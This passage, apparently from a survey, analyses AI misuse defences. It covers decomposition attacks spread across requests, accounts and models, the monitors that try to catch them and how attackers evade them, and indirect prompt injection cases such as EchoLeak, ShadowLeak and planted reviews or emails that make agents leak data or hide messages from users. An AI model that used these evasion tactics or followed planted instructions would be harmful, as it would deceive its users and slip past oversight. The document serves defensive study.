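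OpenAI openly accepts this limit. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the model should refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting, but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. A thief could pose as a shopkeeper, but OpenAI regards that as misuse by a person rather than misbehaviour by the model, and may act against the user's account. An account's history is evidence about z that is unavailable to a check limited to one exchange.

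People can largely agree on the intent a request *expresses*. In Uppaal and colleagues' study, four annotators confirmed the intended label for 97.8% of the ambiguous requests and for all of the benign and malicious ones. But the researchers had used language models to write these requests, and had rewritten or discarded those with unclear intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, worked with about 9,000 requests from real ChatGPT traffic and found intent "relatively subjective". Their classifier sometimes labelled arguably ambiguous requests as malicious. This second result is the better guide to deployment because the requests came from real traffic.

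*Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes safety classifiers that learn to write down the user's intent before deciding whether a request is harmful. Another model then grades the written intent against a reference annotation. This may improve the classifier and makes its reasoning easier to audit. However, a good grade shows only that the classifier agrees with the annotator, who also had to infer the user's intent.

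The film example shows how heavily the verdict can depend on the guess. The harm and task assessment components both classify the fictional setting as an apparent attempt to get around safeguards, and the final verdict is "unsafe". But a screenwriter might have typed the same sentence, and the response is vague enough that a defender who cared only about whether it gave practical help might reasonably have allowed it.

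Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI propose giving intent less weight. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, answered a technical question but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, they changed the training to reward helpful answers that stay within the safety policy. The model can then give general information when the purpose is unclear, so a wrong guess about intent matters less. They still kept a rule that the model should refuse when a user clearly states an intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable, and this rule decides exchange D.

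The harm in a response is also hard to judge. Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers to ambiguous requests were often unsafe, because they could still reveal useful mechanisms or weak points. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely. A defender who stops guessing at intent must therefore judge how much a given text would help a criminal, which is equally difficult.

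### Harm depends on a policy

The attacker in this threat model succeeds by getting a response that violates the defender's policy. A fuller notation would be L_P(x, y), where P is the policy. A company that runs phishing simulations for clients might label exchange B safe because it sells realistic phishing emails, while a general chatbot provider has good reason to label it unsafe.

Policies also change over time, so the correct label for the same request and response can change. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI used to ask whether a request sought, or closely resembled, advice on wrongdoing, and now asks whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A broad overview of the methods car thieves use is acceptable under the newer rule, but would probably have been refused under the older one.

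The disagreement is sharper over translation. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should stop when it finds harmful material in a text it has to process, as a professional translator would. They gave nine models harmful texts with ordinary tasks attached, and on average 51.2% of the translation requests led to responses they counted as harmful. The October 2025 Model Spec, by contrast, permits limited requests to translate restricted content supplied by the user, provided the model adds nothing dangerous. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text and many other tools could translate it. At least some of the responses Chu and colleagues count as failures would be correct under that rule, so applying it could lower the measured failure rate without any change in the models'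 behaviour.

OpenAI introduced a reorganised Model Spec in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the general approach in these examples probably still holds, even if particular rules have moved or changed.

Thota and colleagues treat this flexibility as an advantage, and it is one for developers, who can change the definitions of harm by editing written instructions, without retraining a model. But it also makes results harder to compare, because the test collections Thota and colleagues use come from many research groups with their own definitions of harm.

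### Attackers who never write the request

Thota and colleagues include indirect prompt injection among the threats they cover, but they describe an attacker who sends requests to the application. In indirect injection, the attacker may never use the application. The user who sends the request is usually the victim, so a search for bad intent in that user's words will find none.

The pair (x, y) also omits the document d that carries the attacker's instruction, but the correct label depends on (x, d, y). In the hiring tool, a doctored CV and a strong, honest one can come with the same request and lead to the same high score, so a defender who reads only x and y cannot tell the two cases apart.

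A developer can partly fix this by passing the fetched document to the check along with the request. The check then has a different task, which is to decide whether the response follows instructions from someone who had no authority to give them. Comparing the request with the response still helps when the application does something the user never asked for, such as forwarding files after a request for a summary. It helps much less when the attacker wants a false answer to the question the user asked, as with the inflated CV score.

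## Harm put together from several harmless-looking answers

A check that reads each request together with its response can judge every exchange correctly and still let a harmful project through. For example, someone can split a secret digit across two sheets by writing a random digit on the first and, on the second, the digit that makes their sum end in the secret. Either sheet alone reveals nothing, since it is compatible with all ten possible secrets, but anyone who has both can add the digits and recover the secret. If a model gave out the two sheets in separate exchanges, L(x, y) would be 0 for each exchange, and the check would miss the harm of revealing both.

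A user can break a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, then combine the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case from January 2025, when a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to press reports, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and the law on fireworks, but not how to build a bomb. The example is imperfect, because a question about explosive targets hardly looks harmless, and the questions alone don't show how much the answers helped him.

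### Measuring what the attacker learns

A security adversary wins by getting one forbidden output. The inferential adversary that Glukhov and colleagues define has a question, a set of answers that would be dangerous to know, and some prior belief about which answer is right. This attacker sends k requests, collects the responses, and succeeds to the extent that their belief moves towards the forbidden answers. For a question with one correct answer, the measure is *impermissible information leakage*:

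leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the attacker gives to the correct forbidden answer before and after the exchanges. With natural logarithms:

| Belief before | Belief after | Logarithm of the ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

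Belief rises ninefold in both the second and third rows, so they would count as equally dangerous by the logarithm alone. But the attacker in the third row still thinks the correct answer is almost certainly wrong and is unlikely to act on it. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the final belief. They compare belief before and after because an attacker who already knew the answer, as in the last row, has gained almost nothing from the model.

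### What splitting a question achieved in tests

In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues had two small open models try to extract answers from a larger model whose requests and responses were both filtered. They took the questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice set that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and kept only those that the filter flagged as unsafe. They compared decomposition with PAIR, an established automated jailbreak method.

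| Attacker model | Subject | Leakage, decomposition | Leakage, jailbreak | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
| Llama-8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
| Llama-8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The chemistry result for Mistral-7B is not significant, and the largest gap, 0.95 against 0.43, would not be significant after a standard correction for making four comparisons. Assuming natural logarithms, an attacker who starts by guessing among four options would need to end up about 81% sure of the right answer for a leakage of 0.95, and about 55% sure for 0.43. Decomposition also set off the filters less often. In biology, the Mistral attacker triggered 0.34 flags per attack with decomposition and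 1.15 with the jailbreak, over about six exchanges.

Brown and colleagues object to the use of WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them when asked directly, so an attacker would have no reason to split the questions up, and splitting made the answers less accurate. The filter in the 2024 experiment did block direct questions, so the result holds for a system with that filter, but it is much weaker evidence about knowledge that strong models withhold.

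For a harder test, Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 on biology that safety-trained models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and on which several strong models willing to answer agreed. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and the best version of decomposition raised it to 50.6%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, decomposition reached 82.0% and the best jailbreaks 88.7%. Splitting a task therefore helps most against the models that refuse most reliably. Some of the parts did not look harmless, because GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them in one version of the attack. Fifty multiple-choice questions are a small sample, and agreement between models is a weaker standard of correctness than an expert's judgement.

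Stronger models may also give answers that are more useful to an attacker when combined. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 600 harmful goals. They used one fixed model to split each goal into separate requests and combine the answers, and varied only the model that answered. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, a panel of language models generally judged the results from larger models more useful for the harmful goal. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the requests outright and 19.2% partially, yet its combined answers did well in these comparisons. A partial refusal can leave enough information for the attacker to use.

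Liao and colleagues also prove a bound that links this risk to how well a model has learned its training data. Let R be the probability that the combined answers contain something forbidden, and R* the same probability for an ideal model that reproduces the training distribution exactly. If Δ is the model's average excess loss per answer (how far it falls short of that ideal), then

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ / 2).

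As models improve, Δ shrinks and R has to approach R*, which may be high or low depending on what the data contains. With five answers, however, the bound reaches 1 when Δ is 0.4, and at that point it is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Excess loss over a long answer could easily be larger than 0.4. The theorem gives a reason to expect risk to follow capability when the ingredients are in the data, but it probably can't predict how much risk a real model adds.

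### A guarantee and its price

Glukhov and colleagues propose that providers guarantee a limit, ε, on the expected leakage from any one answer, for every request and every prior belief the attacker might hold. These limits add up. Over k answers,

total leakage ≤ k × ε + dependence,

where the last term measures how closely the answers are related to one another once the true answer is fixed. If they are independent in this sense, the term is zero, and 20 answers with ε = 0.05 could leak up to 1.0 in total. In the example of the two sheets, each sheet leaks nothing, so k × ε is zero, but together they raise the stranger's belief from 0.1 to 1, a leakage of ln(10) ≈ 2.30. The dependence term has to account for all of it. The bound still holds, but limiting each answer separately has achieved nothing.

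One way to enforce the limit is *randomised response*. The system returns the model's real answer with probability t, and otherwise an empty reply, where

t = ε / (largest expected leakage from one answer), up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the worst answer could leak 1.15. With ε = 0.05, t is about 0.043, so users would get a real answer to about one request in 23. Limiting the total leakage from 20 independent answers to 0.05 would require ε = 0.0025, and users would then get a real answer to about one request in 460.

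If an empty reply is worthless, honest users keep only a share t of the system's usefulness. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any mechanism with this guarantee, an honest user can learn at most ε, plus whatever the answer conveys about permitted matters and whatever the user wants to know that is distinct from the attacker's question. A toxicologist and a poisoner may need the same fact, and if they send the same request, the mechanism must treat them alike. The loss to honest users could be small where honest and harmful questions have little in common. But decomposition uses questions about ordinary subjects, which makes it hard to decide where the restriction should apply.

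The guarantee also requires the provider to know what attackers might already believe. In the experiment, the researchers could read this from the attacker model's probabilities for each option, but they couldn't do the same for a person. For an attacker whose starting belief is 0.001, one decisive answer leaks ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9, and t falls to 0.7% for the same ε of 0.05. As the starting belief approaches zero, the possible leakage grows without limit, so covering complete novices would require the provider to withhold almost everything.

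The provider would also need a list of forbidden questions and their dangerous answers. A multiple-choice test comes with such a list, but one is harder to write for a real project, such as a fraud, because the project can succeed in many ways and providers' policies differ. For now, the theory is more useful for showing what complete protection would require than for designing a working filter.

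### Multi-turn jailbreaks and separate sessions

A *multi-turn jailbreak* also uses several messages, but it ends in a forbidden output. The user starts with harmless requests and gradually escalates until the model produces content it would have refused at the start. A filter that reads the final response can in principle catch this. Decomposition never needs a forbidden output, so a defender has to connect several exchanges to find the harm.

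*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared ways of delivering the same parts of a harmful task to nine models. The goals were a phishing kit and an incendiary device, and an attack succeeded if the combined answers met at least half the items on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the parts came in one request, 26% over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% in separate sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the parts were spread further apart, which supports the explanation that models refuse less when they cannot connect the parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed no meaningful increase, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular product.

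### Monitoring one conversation

The smallest extension of a pair-level check is a monitor that reads the whole conversation. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues developed one in 2025 that evaluates the accumulated requests after each new message. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi included its prompts in a test of 17 monitor set-ups on conversations with AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026).

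Pramod and colleagues asked both whether a monitor flags a harmful conversation and when. They define a *harm window* that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one example, the window opens at message 25, where the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and closes at message 68, where it sends off the stolen data. Some of the results on split-up tasks, with Gemma 4 as the monitor, were:

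| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The tasks together, given the conversation so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation so far | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| The accumulated requests and tool results (one of the 2025 prompts) | 0.95 | 94% | 14% |

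*AUC* is the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful conversation a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The other two columns allow a false positive rate of up to 10%, which would be far too high for most products.

Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag stops the attack, so it is not a failure from a security standpoint alone, but the researchers count it as one because it interrupts the agent before it has done anything harmful. Many early flags fell on preparatory steps. A related test suggests that the monitors partly react to how a request sounds. When the agent refused at the first harmful point, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28–48% of the conversations with most models.

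The monitor that read only the current message also did surprisingly well, so many of the parts in this benchmark must have been recognisable from the agent's actions alone. The results may therefore overstate how well monitors would do against more careful attackers. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and language models marked where each harm window began.

### Monitoring one account

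An attacker can escape a conversation monitor by starting a new chat. The provider can respond by collecting evidence for each account, as Brown and colleagues did in 2025. They first measured how well a filter could recognise individual requests. Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split-up tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks, which favours the defender, raised these to 0.89 and 0.76, but the parts remained harder to recognise.

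They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests in a buffer and asked a model to judge the user from those. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained filter judged the user, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama-3-70B. Keeping the most suspicious requests also works better than keeping the most recent ones, because an attacker's ordinary requests soon push the important ones out of a recent history. Even so, mixing enough ordinary traffic in with the attack caused many more false positives for every classifier they tested.

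Isak and Dressman instead keep a record of what the user has obtained. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model reads the application's responses and marks which components they contain. The system keeps these marks permanently for each account and flags the user once they cover a large enough share of any one list. Repeated or irrelevant sessions add no marks.

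| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session judged alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Accumulated components (Magnet) | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from connecting the sessions at all. The test had 336 scenarios, and if half were attacks, Magnet caught about 51 more attacks than the session-by-session detector but only about five more than the one that kept suspicious messages. Magnet is a one-sided defence because it tracks outputs across sessions but ignores the requests. Isak and Dressman chose this design because users can easily disguise their intentions, while the outputs show what they have gained. But Magnet can't detect an attack whose components no expert has listed, and an honest security tester may collect the same components as a criminal.

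### Monitoring many accounts

Attackers can also open more accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2025 study, describes a monitor that looks for related activity across accounts as it happens. The monitor scores each new request for suspicion and groups it with similar material from other users. When a group collects enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related contexts together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Only a small share of requests needs this slower step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

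The researchers split up hacking exercises and hid the pieces in ordinary coding and web conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor detected 65.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for a monitor that read each context alone. At a looser setting, it detected 85.0% with 4.3% false positives, while the single-context monitor had 9.0% false positives at the same detection rate. An attack counts as detected if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests, even if others have already succeeded. The advantage narrowed as the share of harmless traffic grew, and real services probably have a much higher share than this test did.

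Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that rewording could scatter an attack across several groups and delay its detection, so the researchers changed the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop them tend to try many variants across sessions and accounts.

Liao and colleagues treat the same problem as a search. They trained a small model to find past requests that serve the same hidden goal, even when the wording and subject differ, then gave a safety classifier the new request and its closest matches. A classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B recognised 49.5% of requests serving harmful goals when given one match and 76.5% when given five. But when the researchers added misleading near-matches to a bank of 50,000 real user requests, the top search result served the same goal for only 51–62%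 of harmful requests, depending on the search model. A provider would also have to store and search users' histories, and could block an innocent person by mistaking unrelated requests for parts of a plot.

### When accounts cannot be linked

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove a limit that applies to all such monitors. Three accounts could send the same three requests at the same times whether three strangers use the answers separately or one person combines them. The service receives identical traffic in both cases, so every monitor makes the same decisions (apart from any random choices), although only the second case contains an attack.

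Request–response checks share this limit. The service produces the responses from the requests, so they contain no information about who will combine them later.

Sun and colleagues also calculate the trade-off. To stop a task, a defender only has to deny the attacker one necessary part. But if honest users ask for the same part and nothing distinguishes them from the attacker, the defender must block them too. Let B be the expected number of honest requests the defender can afford to block, and D the number it would have to block to stop every task. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the lowest achievable success rate on the least protected task is

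max(0, 1 − B / D).

Their data has 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same parts, with D = 1,998. Stopping every task would therefore mean blocking 17.5% of those honest requests. If the defender could block only 1% of them, or about 114, the attacker would still succeed at least 94% of the time.

The defender does better if honest users return through recognisable accounts while attackers use new ones, because new accounts then deserve more suspicion, but retries remove this advantage. An attacker who adapted to which requests the service allowed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed approach. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including versions of the 2025 conversation monitor and the cross-account grouping method, and each either failed to stop the attacks or blocked more honest requests than the researchers' limit.

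These results are compatible with the more encouraging ones from Brown and colleagues in 2026, whose attacks differed in subject from most of the surrounding traffic and had related parts that resembled one another. Sun and colleagues instead matched every part of an attack with honest requests for the same thing. How well cross-account monitoring works in practice must depend largely on which situation is more common, and establishing that would take real traffic logs.

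The proof also assumes that attackers can obtain unlinkable accounts freely. Brown and colleagues (2025) point out that new accounts take effort to create and often require payment details or verification, and that switching between them may look unusual. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something beyond the text, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. Stronger identity checks would help, but they reduce privacy and may exclude honest users who can't or won't identify themselves.

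### Misuse spread over several models

Even perfect records at one company would not show the whole attack if the attacker also used models elsewhere. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied attackers who give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong, well-protected model and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model with fewer restrictions. The combination produced vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. The strong model can therefore contribute to misuse without producing a malicious output.

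Brown and colleagues criticise this evidence too. Strong models would answer Jones and colleagues' example tasks without refusing, so the experiment could not show that splitting the tasks got past a safeguard. This weakens the experiment as a test of evasion, but not as a demonstration that two models can achieve more together.

Attackers combine models in practice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model, and that such actors may turn to different models at different stages of their work. A provider of one of these models may hold only the harmless part of the record. OpenAI publishes its case studies partly to help other companies recognise such activity, but the reports reach them only after the event.

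## Prompt injection by third parties

Unlike someone who splits a harmful task across accounts or models, the user in indirect prompt injection is honest. The attacker is whoever wrote a web page, email or CV that the application reads. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this threat when most researchers still assumed that the person typing the request was the attacker. They showed that text planted where Microsoft's Bing Chat would retrieve it could steer the chatbot's answers to other people.

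The harm comes from the response, which may mislead the user, for instance with a false summary or by presenting a scam site as trustworthy. It may also leak private data to the attacker or take an action the user never wanted, such as sending an email. The attacker usually gets no reply and can't see the conversation, but one planted document can affect everyone whose application reads it.

The victim is usually the user or the user's employer, but it can be someone else. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested shopping agents that read product reviews, ratings and sellers' descriptions, all of which ordinary marketplace participants can write. A planted review that steers an agent towards one product may leave the shopper with a good purchase but harm competing sellers and the platform, whose rankings no longer reflect real opinion. Across four combinations of agent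 and model, indirect injections succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, and attacks on sellers were the most likely to work.

### The injected task

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, define the attack in terms of two tasks. The *target task* is what the application is supposed to do, and the *injected task* is what the attacker wants done. Let x be the instruction for the target task, which may come from the user, the developer or both. Let d be the data to process, M the model, and ⊕ the joining of two texts. Without an attack, the application returns

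y = M(x ⊕ d).

The injected task has its own instruction x_e and data d_e. The attacker combines these with the original data by some method A, and the application then returns a different response:

d* = A(d, x_e, d_e)
y* = M(x ⊕ d*)

The attack succeeds if the application performs the injected task instead of the target task. In a hiring tool, the target task might be to say whether a candidate has three years' experience, and the injected task might be to answer "yes" regardless of the candidate's experience. The attacker can change d but not x. The attacker knows that the application uses a language model, but doesn't know which model or what its instructions are.

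This definition separates injection from ordinary lying. A candidate who invents three years of experience also gets a false "yes", but the application has performed the target task correctly on false data. No defence against injection would catch that lie, though a reference check would.

The words "instead of" are too narrow for agents, which can do what the user asked and what the attacker asked in the same run. Wang and colleagues therefore record two results for each run:

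| | User's task completed | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | Stealthy parasitism | Compounded failure |
| Attack fails | Robust behaviour | Misaligned disruption |

Attacks on the user succeeded in about half of all runs and usually did not disrupt the user's task. Liu and colleagues' definition, read literally, would exclude many of these cases, although they are the ones a user is least likely to notice. It is better to count an attack as successful whenever the application performs the injected task, whether or not it also performs the user's task.

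### How injection differs from jailbreaking

*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, October 2026) proposed a test for distinguishing prompt injections from jailbreaks. It divides the model's context into the system instructions s, the user's message u, and data d, such as documents and tool results. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on. An attack is an injection only if the attacker's text overrides an instruction in s or u, however the attack is worded. A jailbreak instead targets the model's own safety training.

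Three harmless cases illustrate the difference, using a model trained not to swear:

| Case | Injection? | Jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text in a review makes a shop's support chatbot recommend a competitor, against the shop's instructions | Yes | No |
| A user talks a bare model, with no system instructions, into swearing | No | Yes |
| A web page makes an assistant swear at a user who asked for a summary | Yes | Yes |

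The first case shows why a model that resists jailbreaks may still be easy to attack with prompt injection. Safety training doesn't teach a model to avoid recommending a kettle from another shop. The recommendation is wrong only because of who runs the chatbot and what they told it to do.

The test also covers *direct* injection, in which the user is the attacker and overrides the developer's instructions, as the dishonest recruiter does. Most finished products have system instructions, so many jailbreaks of products also count as injections. Jailbreaks that aren't injections are easiest to find in tests of models without system instructions.

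*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) instead defines injection as getting the attacker's text into the context, and jailbreaking as getting past whatever would then stop the model from acting on it, including the developer's instructions. Under these definitions, the attack on the support chatbot involved both. Damianakis and Psounis's definitions are more useful for deciding who has been wronged, because they separate the provider's rules from the developer's and the user's, while Brodt and colleagues' are more useful for working out where an attack could have been stopped.

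### Checking an action against the request

Since the user's request is harmless, a defender has to check whether the response or action follows from that request. For instance, paying a bill is normal only if the user asked for it.

One of the ten defences that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 was a simple version of this idea, which checked whether the response was a valid answer to the target task. In the hiring tool, this check would catch a poem returned in place of a yes or no, but it would miss a false "yes", because "yes" is a valid answer even when an injection caused it. Liu and colleagues found none of the ten defences sufficient.

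Google has built a more elaborate version into its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that reads web pages and proposes each action, such as adding a shirt to a basket. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If it rejects the action, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures the planner can hand control back to the user.

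The critic receives a description of the proposed action but none of the raw page content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly, but the critic also has less information to judge by. A check that also read the page could find the planted instruction, but might also be manipulated by it. Google's choice seems sensible for actions, where a short description often shows whether they belong to the task. It would be much less useful for summaries, because nobody can tell whether a summary is accurate without the original. Parker gives no success rates, so the practical benefit is unknown.

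### Attacks that fit the request

Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request is a poor way to detect prompt injection when the attacker's goal is close to the user's. If a user asks an agent to buy a good kettle, buying the one recommended in a planted review is consistent with the request. Wang and colleagues found that the similarity between the injected goal and the user's intent affected how vulnerable the agents were. The comparison is also less informative when the user gives the agent more discretion, because the request then specifies less about what the agent should do.

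*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition built around such cases. In one of its 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message leads the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking emails as read is a normal part of sorting an inbox and the summary looks complete, so the user doesn't find out until the deadline has passed.

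In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model confirmed that the final reply gave the user no sign of it. Many agents keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect properly. A filter that reads only the final message can't see the harmful action either, so for an agent, "the response" has to include every tool call. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, argue more generally that defences designed for systems that take in and return text do not carry over cleanly to systems that act.

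All 13 models in the competition proved vulnerable. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025 and since replaced. These rates look low beside the 42% to 69% for shopping agents, but the two studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues built a fixed set of attack templates and refined them in pilot runs. The competition counted every attempt, including first drafts that participants abandoned:

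8,648 successes ÷ 271,588 attempts = 3.2%
8,648 successes ÷ 67,634 attempts submitted for judging = 12.8%

Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit, so the higher figure favours the attackers. Neither figure is an estimate of how often real attacks succeed, because participants could read the conversation before the injection point and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker would rarely know. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, which is more worrying for defenders. The rate should have fallen if participants had been running out of a small number of weaknesses.

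### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. Microsoft described it as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network, in a record published on 11 June 2025 and reproduced by GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws. The attacker needed no account on the victim's system, and the victim did not have to click on anything.

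*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) identifies four things that made an attack on Copilot possible: an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to the organisation's files and messages, its tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a route for data to leave. Email, file access and outgoing connections all have legitimate uses, but together the four let the researchers who found the flaw make Copilot collect internal data and send it out in a request that an attacker could observe.

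Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft's score was higher because Microsoft also judged that the effects could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

There is no sign that anyone used EchoLeak against real customers. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected, and three days after the disclosure the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation. The repair was slow. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the security company Aim Security discovered the flaw in January. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft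 had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

The data left through an outgoing request, so a check on the text shown to the user could easily have missed the leak. In a related 2025 demonstration, ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from a connected Gmail account. The agent sent the data from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software might have had no record of it. In such cases, only the company running the agent may be able to compare the agent's action with the user's request.

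### From injection to promptware

Greshake and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that injected text could behave like malicious software, by stealing data, surviving between sessions and spreading to other users. In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues turned this comparison into a full account of what they call *promptware*, meaning malicious software that consists of prompts and runs through an application's language model. They divide an attack into seven stages:

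1. initial access, which is the prompt injection itself
2. privilege escalation, which is the jailbreak
3. reconnaissance
4. persistence
5. command and control
6. lateral movement, to other applications or users
7. actions on objective, such as data theft or unauthorised payments

An attack may skip or merge stages. For example, an attacker who wants something the model would do anyway doesn't need a jailbreak. Brodt and colleagues mainly argue that injection only gives the attacker access, so developers should also defend the later stages.

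Researchers examined 36 studies and incidents and found that attacks had grown from about three stages to five over three years. They report in their abstract that at least 21 attacks crossed four or more stages, but in their introduction they give the figure as at least 15. Both figures show that long attacks are possible, but not that they are common, because the researchers chose prominent cases and many were demonstrations.

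Injected text that an application saves in its memory is particularly hard for a check on requests and responses to catch. The application may act on the text in a later session, when the user's request is innocent and every document the application has just read is clean. The check would need a record of where each item in memory came from.

Prompt injections already appear on the open web, but they are rare. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement showing that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These counts don't show how many agents read the pages or followed the injected instructions.

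### Detecting injected text

Developers can try to recognise injected instructions or limit what untrusted text can cause. Researchers often compare the two approaches on *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment with 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or making bank transfers, and 629 security test cases. An agent uses tools to carry out a user's task, and one tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction. An attack succeeds if the agent achieves the attacker's goal. The *utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes.

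*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the results of AgentDojo's built-in defences on 76 tasks. With no defence and no attack, the agent completed 51 of them.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | 25.4% | 63 |
| Classifier that looks for injections | 7.9% | 32 |
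| Choose the permitted tools before reading anything | 6.5% | 53 |

A fourth defence, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, left the attack success rate at 40.2%. The classifier and the tool filter stopped attacks about equally well, given the margin of error on the tool filter's 6.5% attack success rate (4.0% to 9.3%). But the classifier reduced the number of tasks the agent completed from 51 to 32, and the tool filter didn't reduce it. All these runs used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so the comparison between defences is more informative now than the rates. Newer classifiers score much better on collections of labelled injections, but those scores don't measure how many tasks an agent could still finish.

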